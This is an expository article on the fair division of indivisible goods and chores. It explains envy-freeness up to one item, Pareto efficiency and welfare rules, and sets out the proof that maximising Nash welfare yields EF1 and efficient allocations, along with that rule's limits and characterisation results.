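# Maximum Nash welfare and the fair division of goods and chores

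## What are EF1, Pareto efficiency and welfare maximisation?

Fair division is the study of how to share resources or burdens among people whose preferences differ. Common examples are inheritances, divorce settlements, seats on popular courses and household chores. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) traces the first formal model to 1948, when Steinhaus described how to divide a cake that can be cut anywhere. Much recent research deals with items that must go whole to one person, such as paintings, houses and work shifts.

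Researchers usually want a division to be fair and to waste nothing. If everyone wants the items, a simple rule achieves a good measure of both by picking the division that maximises the product of the utilities people get from their shares. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved this in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, and the not-for-profit website Spliddit has used the rule to divide goods since May 2016. In *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024) showed that no fixed function of people's utilities, including the product, can play the same role for chores, which are unwelcome items. Stating either result exactly requires some definitions.

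### Agents, items and values

An *instance* is a division problem with *n* agents, a set of indivisible items, and each agent's numerical value for each item. An *allocation* gives every item to exactly one agent. The set of items that agent *i* receives is her *bundle*, written *Aᵢ*.

Utilities are *additive*, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle, *uᵢ(S)*, is the sum of her values for the items in it. Someone who values a lamp at 3 and a chair at 4 values the pair at 7. This excludes cases where an item's value depends on what else the agent has. Hsu's example is dog food, which is useful to a person who has a dog and a waste of space to a person who has only a cat. Additivity means that agents need to report only one number per item, which Spliddit's users do by spreading 1,000 points over the goods. Caragiannis and colleagues consider the assumption indispensable in practical applications.

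An item is a *good* for an agent who values it positively and a *chore* for an agent who values it negatively. A family heirloom that all the siblings want is a good, and a bathroom that nobody wants to clean is a chore. Agents can also disagree about whether an item is a good or a chore. In *Mixed Fair Division*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) give the example of cooking, a household task that one family member enjoys and another finds torturous. A *mixed manna* is a collection that may contain goods, chores and items that agents disagree about. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) give the example of partners who break up a business and have to divide its liabilities as well as its assets.

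### Envy, and envy up to one item

Agent *i* envies agent *j* if *uᵢ(Aᵢ) < uᵢ(Aⱼ)*, that is, if she values *j*'s bundle more than her own. An allocation is *envy-free* (EF) if nobody envies anybody. No rule can guarantee envy-freeness when items are indivisible. If two siblings both want one painting, whoever goes without it envies the other. If there is a single chore, whoever has to do it envies the one who doesn't. More items do not necessarily help. As Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) observe in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, somebody gets nothing if agents outnumber the goods and value all of them.

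The usual response is to tolerate envy that a single item can account for. An allocation of goods is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if, whenever *i* envies *j*, some good *g* in *j*'s bundle satisfies

*uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ without g)*.

The removal is hypothetical, and *i* may choose a different good to remove for each agent she compares herself with. Hsu gives an example with two $1 coins and a $5 note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the other coin and the note, Alice compares her $1 with Bob's $6. Without the note, she compares $1 with $1, so the allocation is EF1. If Bob got all three, Alice would have nothing and Bob would still have $2 after the note was removed, so the allocation would not be EF1.

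For chores, EF1 disregards an item in the envious agent's own bundle. Suppose Alice and Bob both value three tasks at −1, −1 and −5. If Alice does the worst task and one of the others, she values her bundle at −6 and Bob's at −1. Without the worst task, her bundle would also be worth −1 to her, so EF1 holds.

Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, cover mixed items by combining the two tests. The envy must vanish after the removal of one item from either bundle: something *i* regards as a good from *j*'s, or something she regards as a chore from her own. She may not do both at once. Liu and colleagues work through an instance with these values (the names and letters here are new):

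| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that Alice gets b and c, Bob gets a, and Carol gets d. Alice values her own bundle at −3 and the other two at −1 and −2, so she envies both Bob and Carol. Without c, which is a chore for her, her bundle is worth −1 to her and she envies neither. Bob values his own bundle at 1 and Alice's at 3, but Alice's is worth only 1 to him without c. He also envies Carol, but d is her only item, so removing it ends his envy. Carol values her own bundle at 1 and Alice's at 2, but Alice's is worth nothing to her without c. The allocation is EF1 because removing a single item is enough to end each case of envy.

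A weaker standard compares each agent's bundle with an equal share of all the items instead of with other agents' bundles. An allocation is *proportional up to one item* (PROP1) if each agent gets at least 1/*n* of her value for all the items, or would after gaining one good from someone else or losing one of her own chores. Aziz and colleagues give a short proof that EF1 implies PROP1. Let *b* be the most that one such change could add to agent *i*'s utility. EF1 gives *uᵢ(Aᵢ) + b ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ)* for every *j*, including *i* herself. Adding these *n* inequalities shows that *n(uᵢ(Aᵢ) + b)* is at least her value for all the items, and dividing by *n* gives PROP1.

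PROP1 does not imply EF1. In the table, suppose Alice gets c and d, Bob gets a, and Carol gets b. Carol values her bundle at 0, but adding c would raise this to 2, above her equal share of 4/3. Alice and Bob also meet the condition, so the allocation is PROP1. But it is not EF1, because Carol still values Alice's bundle at 1 after c is removed from it.

### Pareto efficiency

In the table's EF1 allocation, Alice dislikes both of her items, b and c, and Bob would like to have them. Giving them to Bob raises Alice's utility from −3 to 0 and Bob's from 1 to 4, and leaves Carol's unchanged. A change that makes at least one agent better off and nobody worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, and an allocation that allows none is *Pareto efficient* (PO). The alternatives considered here are allocations of whole items. Under a stronger version, fractional Pareto efficiency (fPO), they also include allocations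 that split items.

Pareto efficiency alone is easy to achieve. If one agent values every good positively, giving her all the goods is Pareto efficient, because any other allocation would make her worse off. But this allocation is very unfair. If another agent values at least two of the goods positively, it violates EF1, because that agent would still envy her after any one good was removed from her bundle.

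EF1 alone is also easy to achieve, at least for goods. In *round-robin*, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each picks her favourite among the remaining goods. To see why the result is EF1 for any given agent, we can divide the sequence of picks into phases, with a new phase starting each time she picks. She picks first in each phase, so she values her good at least as much as the one that any other agent takes in that phase. The only goods outside these phases are those that others took before her first turn, at most one each. Removing that good from its owner's bundle therefore eliminates any envy she has of that owner.

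The same procedure works if all the items are chores, where the item to disregard is the agent's last pick. It can fail when goods and chores are mixed. Aziz and colleagues give an example with two agents who both value the four items at 2, −3, −3 and −3. The first picker takes the good and later one chore, for a total of −1, and the second gets two chores, for a total of −6. Dropping one chore raises the second agent's total only to −3, which is still below −1. Removing the good from the first agent's bundle lowers its value only to −3, which is still above −6. A variant called double round-robin, which hands out the chores in one order and the remaining items in the reverse order, restores EF1.

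Even for goods, round-robin can be wasteful. It gives the agents the same number of items, give or take one. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024), in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, mention it as a way to get EF1 where the rules demand such balance. Where they do not, the equal count can block trades of one good for several. Consider five goods:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
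| Alice | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both agents rank the goods in the same order, so they pick from left to right. If Alice starts, she gets a, c and e, worth 12 to her, and Bob gets b and d, worth 11 to him. But Bob values a highly, while Alice values it only slightly more than b. If she trades a for his b and d, her total rises to 14 and his to 16. If Bob starts instead, a trade can still help both agents. He gets 22 and Alice gets 8, but trading her b for his c and e would raise his total to 24 and hers to 9. Each pick is sensible when it is made, but agents who take one good per turn can't exchange one valuable good for two lesser ones.

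Getting both properties at once is therefore the hard part. Caragiannis and colleagues found by computer simulation that even the EF1 allocation with the largest total utility can fail to be Pareto efficient.

### Welfare functions

Another approach is to score every allocation and take the best. A *welfare function* turns the agents' utilities, *(u₁, …, uₙ)*, into one number that rises when everyone's utility rises. A *welfarist rule* picks, in every instance, an allocation that maximises this number. Celine and colleagues let the rule break ties arbitrarily. For chores, the natural counterpart minimises a fixed function of the agents' costs.

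The function must rise because, as Yuen and Suksompong (2023) note in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, a constant function would give every allocation the same score. The rule could then choose any allocation, so it would not guarantee EF1.

A welfarist rule uses the same function in every instance, and the function's only input is the list of the agents' utilities. The list does not include which items produced those utilities or how an agent values anyone else's bundle. A rule that first divides each agent's utility by her value for all the items, for example, is not welfarist, because that value is not in the list.

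Three welfare functions are common. The *sum* of utilities is the utilitarian standard, and the *minimum*, the utility of the worst-off agent, is the egalitarian one. Caragiannis and colleagues associate these with Bentham and Rawls respectively. The *product* is called *Nash welfare*, after John Nash, who studied it in his work on bargaining. The maximum Nash welfare rule, or MNW, maximises this product. When all utilities are positive, this is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, uses this to place the sum and the product in one family, in which a rule applies an increasing function to each utility and adds up the results.

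Rules that maximise a welfare score usually choose Pareto-efficient allocations, because a Pareto improvement would usually raise the score. But if any agent has zero utility, the product of utilities is zero and can stay zero when another agent gains. The minimum utility does not change when only a better-off agent gains, so a rule that maximises it needs a sensible way to break ties.

A welfare function depends only on each agent's utility for its own bundle, whereas EF1 also depends on how agents value each other's bundles. Suppose two agents hold one good each, and both value both goods at 1. The utilities are (1, 1) and there is no envy. Now suppose there are four identical goods, worth 1 each to the first agent and 1/3 each to the second, and the first agent holds one while the second holds three. The utilities are again (1, 1), but the first agent values the other bundle at 3, and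 still at 2 after a good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1. Every welfare function gives these two allocations the same score, so maximising one rules out the second allocation only if another allocation of the four goods scores higher. The product of utilities rules it out, because giving each agent two goods yields utilities of 2 and 2/3, whose product is 4/3 rather than 1.

An example from Eckart and colleagues shows how far the three functions can diverge. Ten identical goods are worth 1 each to the first agent and 1 billion each to the second. The first agent gets *k* of them.

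- The sum is *k* + (10 − *k*) billion. Every good that goes to the first agent costs almost a billion, so the maximum is at *k* = 0 and the second agent gets all ten.
- The minimum equals *k* as long as the second agent has at least one good, and 0 if she has none. It is largest at *k* = 9, so the first agent gets nine.
- The product is *k*(10 − *k*) billion. It reaches 25 billion at *k* = 5, against 24 billion at *k* = 4 or 6, so each agent gets five.

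All eleven ways of splitting ten identical goods between two people are Pareto efficient, since neither person can gain a good unless the other loses one. Only the equal split is EF1, because the two bundles may differ by at most one good, and with ten goods that means five each.

The second agent's value of a billion per good affects which allocations maximise the minimum and the sum, but not which maximise the product. If the second agent also valued each good at 1, five each would maximise the minimum, and the sum would be 10 however the agents shared the goods. Five each would still maximise the product, because multiplying one agent's values by a constant multiplies the product of every allocation by the same constant. Envy does not depend on the scale either, since each agent compares bundles using only her own values.

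## Why does maximising the product of utilities give EF1 and Pareto efficiency for goods?

When all the items are goods and values are additive, an allocation with the largest possible product of utilities is both Pareto efficient and EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues presented this theorem at a conference in 2016 and published the journal version in 2019. The short proof shows that if an allocation lacks either property, some other allocation has a larger product. We first assume that at least one allocation gives every agent positive utility, so the largest product is positive.

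Pareto efficiency is easier to prove than EF1. If all utilities are positive, a Pareto improvement raises at least one factor of the product and lowers none, which makes the product larger. An allocation that maximises the product therefore has no Pareto improvement.

EF1 is harder to prove, because envy depends on how agents value each other's bundles, while the product depends only on how they value their own. The proof shows that if one agent would still envy another whichever good we removed from the other's bundle, then moving some good from that bundle to the envious agent would raise the product.

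### Choosing which good to move

Not every transfer works. Consider these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose Alice has a, and Bob has b, c and d. Their utilities are 2 and 11, and the product is 22. Alice values Bob's bundle at 6, and still at 4 without any one of its goods, so the allocation is not EF1. Any of Bob's goods would double Alice's utility, but they differ in what they are worth to Bob:

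| Good moved to Alice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| b | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| c | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| d | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Moving b would end Alice's envy but lower the product. It would also be wasteful, because if she then traded b back for c and d, she and Bob would each have a utility of 6. Moving d gives a product of 40, the largest of any allocation of these goods. Alice then values both bundles at 4, and neither agent envies the other.

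A simple test shows which transfers raise the product. Let *x* be the receiver's utility before the transfer and *y* the giver's, and suppose the good is worth *p* to the receiver and *q* to the giver. The transfer changes the product of their utilities from *xy* to *(x + p)(y − q)*. Multiplying this out shows that the product rises exactly when *py > q(x + p)*, or

*q/y < p/(x + p)*.

The left side is the fraction of utility that the giver loses, and the right side is the fraction of the receiver's new utility that comes from the good. Transferring d gives 1/11 and 2/4, so the product rises, while transferring b gives 6/11 and 2/4, so it falls.

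### The proof of EF1

Suppose an allocation gives every agent positive utility but is not EF1. Then there are agents *i* and *j* such that *i* would still envy *j* no matter which single good was removed from *j*'s bundle. The proof shows that moving a particular good from *j* to *i* would increase the product of utilities.

1. **Choose the good.** Among the goods in *Aⱼ* that *i* values positively, let *g* be one with the smallest ratio *uⱼ(g)/uᵢ(g)*. This is the good that costs *j* least for each unit of value it brings *i*. At least one such good exists, because otherwise *i* would value the bundle at zero and would not envy it. In the example, the ratios are 3 for b, 2 for c and 1/2 for d, so *g* is d.

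2. **Compare it with the whole bundle.** Call the smallest ratio *r*. Every good *h* in the bundle satisfies *uⱼ(h) ≥ r·uᵢ(h)*. For goods that *i* values, this follows from the choice of *r*. For goods that *i* values at zero, the right side is zero and the left side is not negative. Adding these inequalities over the bundle gives *uⱼ(Aⱼ) ≥ r·uᵢ(Aⱼ)*, so

   *uⱼ(g)/uᵢ(g) ≤ uⱼ(Aⱼ)/uᵢ(Aⱼ)*.

In the example, 1/2 is less than 11/6. Rearranging gives *uⱼ(g)/uⱼ(Aⱼ) ≤ uᵢ(g)/uᵢ(Aⱼ)*, so *g*'s share of the bundle's value is no larger for *j* than for *i*.

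3. **Use the envy.** Since *i* would still envy *j* without *g*, we have *uᵢ(Aᵢ) < uᵢ(Aⱼ) − uᵢ(g)*, and therefore *uᵢ(Aᵢ) + uᵢ(g) < uᵢ(Aⱼ)*. Even with *g* added to her own bundle, *i* would have less than the value she places on *j*'s original bundle. For Alice, 4 is less than 6.

4. **Combine the two inequalities.** Replacing *uᵢ(Aⱼ)* by the smaller number from step 3 makes the fraction on the right larger:

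   *uⱼ(g)/uⱼ(Aⱼ) ≤ uᵢ(g)/uᵢ(Aⱼ) < uᵢ(g)/(uᵢ(Aᵢ) + uᵢ(g))*.

   In the example, this reads 1/11 ≤ 2/6 < 2/4.

The outer terms are the two sides of the test, with *i* as the receiver and *j* as the giver, so moving *g* from *j* to *i* raises the product of their utilities. Nobody else's utility changes, so the product of all the utilities rises too. An allocation that violates EF1 therefore never has the largest product, which proves the theorem.

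The EF1 half of the proof compares an allocation only with others that differ in who holds one good. If everyone has positive utility and no transfer of a single good would raise the product, the allocation is EF1. Proving Pareto efficiency requires comparing the allocation with all others, because a Pareto improvement may have to move several goods at once.

### What the proof relies on

The proof uses three facts about goods, additive values and the product.

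The proof depends partly on utilities never being negative. Step 2 depends on this for the goods that *i* values at zero. The efficiency argument does too, because raising one factor raises a product only if the product of the other factors is positive.

The proof also assumes that values are additive. Step 2 adds the values of single goods to get the value of the bundle, and steps 3 and 4 assume that adding *g* to *i*'s bundle raises its value to her by as much as *g* is worth to her alone.

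The third is that rescaling an agent's values doesn't change which allocation maximises the product. The ratio in step 1 divides one person's values by another's, which would normally be meaningless if they used different scales, but here it does no harm. If Bob multiplied all his values by ten, the ratios for every good and for the bundle would all be ten times as large, so the comparison between them would stay the same. Moving d would reduce his utility by 10 out of 110 instead of 1 out of 11.

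### When every product is zero

Sometimes no allocation gives everyone positive utility. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol all want the same two paintings. One of them must go without, so every allocation has a product of zero, and maximising the product rules none of them out. It allows Alice to take both paintings, which violates EF1 because Bob would still envy her if she had only one. In other such instances, it allows a good to go to someone who has no use for it when someone else wants it, which violates Pareto efficiency.

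Caragiannis and colleagues consider this case highly unlikely in practice, but they handle it with a two-stage rule. The rule first finds a largest possible group of agents who can all have positive utility at once. It then divides all the goods within that group to maximise the product of the members' utilities, and everyone else gets nothing. With the paintings, two of the three people get one each. The third envies both, but each has only one painting, so the allocation is EF1.

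An agent has positive utility only if she receives at least one good she values, so we can find the group by matching as many agents as possible with one such good each. Standard matching algorithms do this quickly.

The allocation is Pareto efficient. A Pareto improvement would leave every member of the group with positive utility. If it also helped an outsider, that person would have positive utility too, so the group would not have been the largest possible. If it helped a member, it would raise the product of the group's utilities, which is already at its maximum.

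EF1 holds within the group by the main proof. Suppose that an outsider *i* would still envy a member *j* whichever single good we removed from *j*'s bundle. Since *j* has positive utility, she values some good in her bundle, and *i* must value another good there even after we set that one aside. Moving this other good to *i* would give *i* positive utility and leave *j* with positive utility, which contradicts the group being as large as possible. Hence removing one good from a member's bundle also eliminates an outsider's envy.

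The theorem holds whichever largest group the rule picks, but that choice determines who gets nothing.

### How much each agent is sure to get

EF1 and Pareto efficiency together still allow some poor outcomes. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, one agent values two goods equally and the other values only one of them. Giving both goods to the first agent is Pareto efficient. It is also EF1, since the second agent has no envy once the good he wants is removed. But giving him that good and the first agent the other is obviously better, and this division maximises the product of utilities.

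The *maximin share* is a benchmark for how well maximising the product does beyond EF1. It extends the idea of cutting a cake and letting the other person choose. An agent's maximin share is the most value she can guarantee herself if she divides all the goods into *n* bundles and receives the one she values least. For instance, if three people value each of five identical goods at 200, each person's maximin share is 200, because at least one of the three bundles must contain no more than one good.

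Spliddit's earlier method relied on this standard. It looked first for an envy-free allocation, then for a proportional one, and failing both, gave everyone their maximin share or as large a fraction of it as possible. Among the allocations that met the best achievable standard, it picked the one with the largest total utility. In January 2016, a user dividing furniture with his brothers tried an example with three people and five identical goods, and asked why one person got three goods and the others one each. The method allowed this because everyone got their maximin share and every allocation had the same total utility. Maximising the product instead gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

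Maximising the product does not always give everyone their full maximin share. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that each of the *n* agents gets at least the fraction

*2/(1 + √(4n − 3))*

of it. This is about 62% for two agents, half for three and a third for seven. They also proved that the bound is tight, so no larger fraction would be correct for every instance. The following values follow their construction for three agents, using whole numbers:

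| | x | h₁ | l₁ | h₂ | l₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 199 | 49 | 199 | 49 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The product is largest, at 100 × 3 × 3 = 900, when Alice gets x, Bob gets h₁ and l₁, and Carol gets h₂ and l₂. If Alice also took h₁, her utility would rise to 299, but Bob's would fall from 3 to 1, and the product would be 897. If she took l₁ instead, the product would be 894. Taking more goods would lower it further. Alice's maximin share is 198, because she could divide the goods into one bundle of x, l₁ and l₂, worth 198 to her, and two bundles of one h good each, worth 199 each. Her utility of 100 is barely more than half her maximin share. Values closer to the limit would bring the fraction as near to one half as we liked.

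The proof of the bound uses the same kind of transfer as the proof of EF1. Suppose Alice has utility *x* and values the best good in another agent's bundle at *p*. Moving that good to Alice cannot raise the product, so by the test above, the good must provide at least the fraction *p/(x + p)* of its owner's utility. Moving all the owner's other goods to Alice cannot raise the product either. Together, these conditions imply that she values those other goods at no more than *x²/p*. In the example, this limit is 100²/199, or about 50, and she values the remaining good in Bob's bundle at 49. The more she values the best good in someone's bundle, the less the rest can be worth to her, which limits how much she could secure by dividing everything herself.

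Maximising the product also guarantees agents a larger fraction of their maximin share than EF1 and Pareto efficiency alone, which guarantee only 1/*n*. Suppose that three agents all value two goods at 3 each and another three goods at 1 each. Each agent's maximin share is 3. If two agents each get a large good and a small one, and the third agent gets the remaining small good, the utilities are 4, 4 and 1. This allocation is EF1 and Pareto efficient, but the third agent gets only a third of her maximin share. Maximising the product gives everyone a utility of 3, because the product is then 27 rather than 16.

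The rule does much better on real instances than in the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues tested it on 1,281 instances that people had created on Spliddit, with between 2 and 10 agents and between 3 and 93 goods. In more than 95% of them, every agent got her full maximin share, and no agent got less than three quarters of it in any instance.

The paper also introduced a stricter version of EF1, *envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX), which requires envy to vanish even when the good removed is the one that matters least to the envious agent. Whether an EFX allocation always exists for additive values was still an open problem in October 2026. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an instance with four agents and eight goods, all with positive values, in which no EFX allocation is Pareto efficient. No rule can therefore guarantee both EFX and Pareto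 efficiency, so EFX cannot replace EF1 in the theorem.

### Finding the allocation

Finding the allocation that maximises the product is hard in general. Suppose that two agents have identical values. Their utilities have the same sum in every allocation, so the product is largest when the utilities are as close as possible. If we could find that allocation, we could tell whether the goods divide into two halves of exactly equal value. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, for which none are known. With many agents, the difficulty remains even if all the values are small whole numbers.

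Caragiannis and colleagues found a practical way to solve the problem for the numbers that Spliddit handled. They maximised the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which is equivalent to maximising the product. Optimisation software handles straight lines much better than curves, so they replaced the logarithm curve with line segments that match it at every whole number. The answer was still exact because each user had 1,000 points, so every utility was a whole number no larger than 1,000. Their program solved random instances with 50 agents and 150 goods in less than 30 seconds, and every recorded Spliddit instance in less than three seconds. One user had to divide an inheritance of about 1,400 goods among ten siblings, and the program solved an instance of that size in about 15 seconds. According to the Game Theory Society, which awarded the paper its Kalai Prize in 2024, Spliddit used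 the rule until the site went offline at the end of 2022.

Other researchers have looked for fast algorithms that come close to the maximum, usually measured by the geometric mean of the utilities, which is the *n*th root of the product. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) recounts that the best factor known for additive values was about 69% of the maximum until Viswanathan improved it in 2026 by an estimated 10⁻⁸⁰. Guaranteeing more than about 93.5% is NP-hard. In *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026), Viswanathan lowered this limit to about 93%, assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproved hypothesis about which problems are hard to approximate.

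However, an allocation that only comes close to maximising the product may not be EF1. In the earlier example of ten identical goods, a split of four and six gives 96% of the largest product and 98% of the largest geometric mean, but it is not EF1.

Finding an allocation that is EF1 and Pareto efficient is easier if it doesn't have to maximise the product. *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Garg and Murhekar, 2022) finds one using an approach based on market prices. For any fixed number of agents, this takes time polynomial in the number of goods, whereas maximising the product is NP-hard even for two agents. When the number of agents isn't fixed, the method runs in time polynomial in the number of agents, the number of goods and the size of the largest value, and its allocations are also fractionally Pareto efficient.

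### When values do not add up

The theorem does not hold for every way of valuing bundles. Many goods are partial substitutes, as when a second umbrella is worth less than the first. Values are *submodular* if the value a good adds to a bundle never increases as the bundle grows. Additive values are the special case in which the added value stays the same.

Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which the product fails for submodular values. Each agent can use only two goods, so a bundle is worth the total of the two best goods in it:

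| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

The product is largest, at 4, when Alice has a and b and Bob has c and d. Bob's utility is 2, but he values Alice's bundle at 5, and at 2.5 with either good removed, so the allocation is not EF1. If values added up, moving b to Bob would raise his utility to 4.5 and lower Alice's to 1, increasing the product to 4.5. But Bob can use only two goods, so b would replace c or d and raise his utility to only 3.5, and the product would fall to 3.5. The final steps of the proof fail because a good can be worth less to Bob when added to his bundle than it is by itself.

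In this instance, an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation exists, but the rule does not select it. If Alice gets a and Bob gets the rest, neither envies the other, and neither can gain without the other losing.

The product still gives a weaker guarantee for submodular values, called *marginal EF1*. An agent compares her utility with what the other bundle, minus one good, would *add* to her own. Formally, for some good *g* in *Aⱼ*,

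*uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aᵢ together with Aⱼ without g) − uᵢ(Aᵢ)*.

Bob values his own bundle at 2. If one of Alice's two goods is removed, the other would add only 1.5 to his bundle, so his envy is within the limit set by marginal EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every allocation with the largest product satisfies marginal EF1 and is Pareto efficient. Marginal EF1 implies that each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as the other bundle with one good removed. For additive values, marginal EF1 is the same as EF1.

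Caragiannis and colleagues showed that no rule can guarantee both full EF1 and Pareto efficiency for *subadditive* values, which require only that a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) gives a simple example with one good *a* and three identical goods *b*. Two agents both value a bundle at the number of *b* goods in it, or at 1 if it contains only *a*.

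In this example, an efficient allocation has to separate a from the b goods. If the agent with a also has one b, she can give it away without losing utility, and the other agent gains. If she has two or three, she can take any remaining b goods and hand over a, which leaves the other agent no worse off and makes at least one of them better off. Every efficient allocation therefore gives one agent only a, worth 1, and the other all three b goods, worth 3. The agent with a values the other bundle at 2 even after one good is removed, so no efficient allocation is EF1.

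These values are not submodular, because adding one b good to a bundle that contains only a is worth nothing, but adding a second is worth 1. The 2019 paper left the submodular case open. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) settled it in July 2026 with two agents and eight goods.

The instance has two agents, three goods of type A and five of type B, and the agents care only about how many goods of each type they have. Values rise quickly with the first few goods and then almost level off. In suitable units, no bundle is worth more than 24 to either agent, and any four goods are worth at least 18. EF1 holds only if each agent has exactly four goods. In any other split, one agent has at most three goods and the other has at least five. Removing one good from the larger bundle leaves at least four, so the agent with the smaller bundle would still prefer it to her own.

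There are four ways to give each agent four goods, depending on how many A goods the first agent gets. In each case, another split makes both agents better off:

| First agent's goods in the EF1 split | Utilities | First agent's goods in a better split | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B | 21, 23 | 1 A, 2 B | 22, 24 |
| 1 A, 3 B | 23, 21 | 5 B | 24, 22 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 23, 21 | 5 B | 24, 22 |
| 3 A, 1 B | 19, 23 | 1 A, 2 B | 22, 24 |

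In the second row, the first agent has one A good and three B goods, and the second agent has two of each. If the first agent trades her A good for both of the second agent's B goods, both gain 1. The first agent then has all five B goods, and the second has all three A goods. The second agent values the three A goods at 22 and the first agent's bundle at 23 even without one of its goods, so the new allocation is not EF1.

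In the other improved split, the first agent has one A and two B goods, worth 22 to her. If we remove either an A or a B from the other bundle, she still values it at 23. EF1 therefore requires the agents to hold equal numbers of goods. Every equal division is inefficient, because in each row both agents' utilities could rise by a factor of at least 24/23, or a little over 4%.

Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar independently found an instance with only six goods, and proved that no such instance with two agents and submodular values has fewer. Each good covers a set of elements, these sets can overlap, and a bundle's value is the number of different elements its goods cover. The only two Pareto efficient allocations give the agents utilities of 7 and 5, or 5 and 7. In both, the agent with utility 5 values the other bundle at 6 after any one good is removed from it, so neither allocation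 is EF1.

Both of these instances include goods that add nothing to some bundles, but the conflict can also arise when every extra good adds value. Teh (2026) showed this in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* by taking the eight-good instance, doubling the values in the units used above and adding 1 for each good in a bundle. The first row of the table, for example, becomes an improvement from 46 and 50 to 47 and 53. When every extra good adds value, the conflict can arise between two agents only if there are at least eight goods.

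Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar proved that, for two agents with submodular values, some Pareto-efficient allocation always gives each agent at least two thirds of what she thinks the other's bundle is worth without one good. Maximising the product guarantees only one half, and they showed that no guarantee above three quarters is possible. They also found that if at least one of the two agents has additive values, an allocation that is EF1 and Pareto efficient always exists.

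## Is Nash welfare the only welfare function that works for goods?

Many rules give EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocations of goods. Suksompong notes that a rule could pick any allocation that has both properties, since they concern one instance at a time. Such a rule doesn't have to rank allocations by a fixed function of the agents' utilities. Among the rules that do rank them this way, only the one that maximises the product of utilities guarantees EF1.

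More precisely, the welfare function must be an increasing function of the product. Squaring the product or taking its logarithm changes the scores but not their order, so the rule still picks the same allocations.

### The first two proofs

Suksompong considered rules that apply an increasing function *f* to each agent's utility and maximise the sum. The smallest version of his argument uses three goods, where *y* and *z* can be any positive numbers and *ε* is tiny:

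| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | *y* | *y* |
| Bob | *z − ε* | *z* | *z* |

The rule gives a to Bob, because Alice has no use for it. EF1 then requires Alice and Bob to get one each of b and c. If Alice got both, Bob would have *z − ε* and would value her bundle at *z* even with one good removed. If Bob got all three, Alice would have nothing and would value his bundle at *y* even with either b or c removed.

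The even split must therefore score at least as high as giving Alice both goods, so Alice's gain from a second good, *f(2y) − f(y)*, cannot exceed Bob's loss, *f(2z − ε) − f(z − ε)*. Since *ε* can be as small as we like, and *y* and *z* can be swapped, *f(2x) − f(x)* must be the same for every *x*. The same argument with 2*k* ordinary goods instead of two shows that *f((k + 1)x) − f(kx)* must also be the same for every *x*. A given percentage increase in utility must therefore add the same amount to the score, whatever the agent's starting utility. Suksompong assumed that *f* has a derivative and showed that only logarithms have this property, so the rule must maximise the product of utilities.

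Maximizing the sum of the square roots of utilities, for example, fails this test. If *y* = 100, *z* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, the even split scores √100 + √1.99, or about 11.4. Giving Alice both b and c scores √200 + √0.99, or about 15.1, so the rule leaves Bob with only a.

Yuen and Suksompong extended the result to all welfarist rules, including those that don't score each utility separately, such as maximising a weighted average of the lowest utility and the mean. They used *kn* ordinary goods and one extra good that only one agent values. EF1 again forces an equal split of the ordinary goods, and it follows that

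*f((k + 1)x₁, kx₂, x₃, …) = f(kx₁, (k + 1)x₂, x₃, …)*.

The score stays the same if we multiply one utility by *(k + 1)/k* and divide another by the same factor. Combining such steps gives every rational factor, and continuity extends the result to irrational factors.

Both proofs depend on EF1 fixing exactly how many ordinary goods each agent gets. A more lenient standard would allow several splits, so other welfare functions might still satisfy it.

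### Weaker fairness requirements

An allocation is *envy-free up to k goods* (EF*k*) if removing at most *k* goods from the envied bundle is always enough to end the envy. It is *proportional up to k goods* (PROP*k*) if each agent would reach her equal share after gaining at most *k* more goods. EF*k* implies PROP*k*, but not the other way round. If three agents share 30 identical goods and get 9, 9 and 12, the allocation is PROP1 but not even EF2.

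In October 2026, Celine and colleagues proved that the product is still the only welfare function that works if we replace EF1 by EF*k* or PROP*k*, for any fixed *k* and any number of agents. Letting *k* grow with the number of agents doesn't allow any others, because the theorem holds separately for each number of agents.

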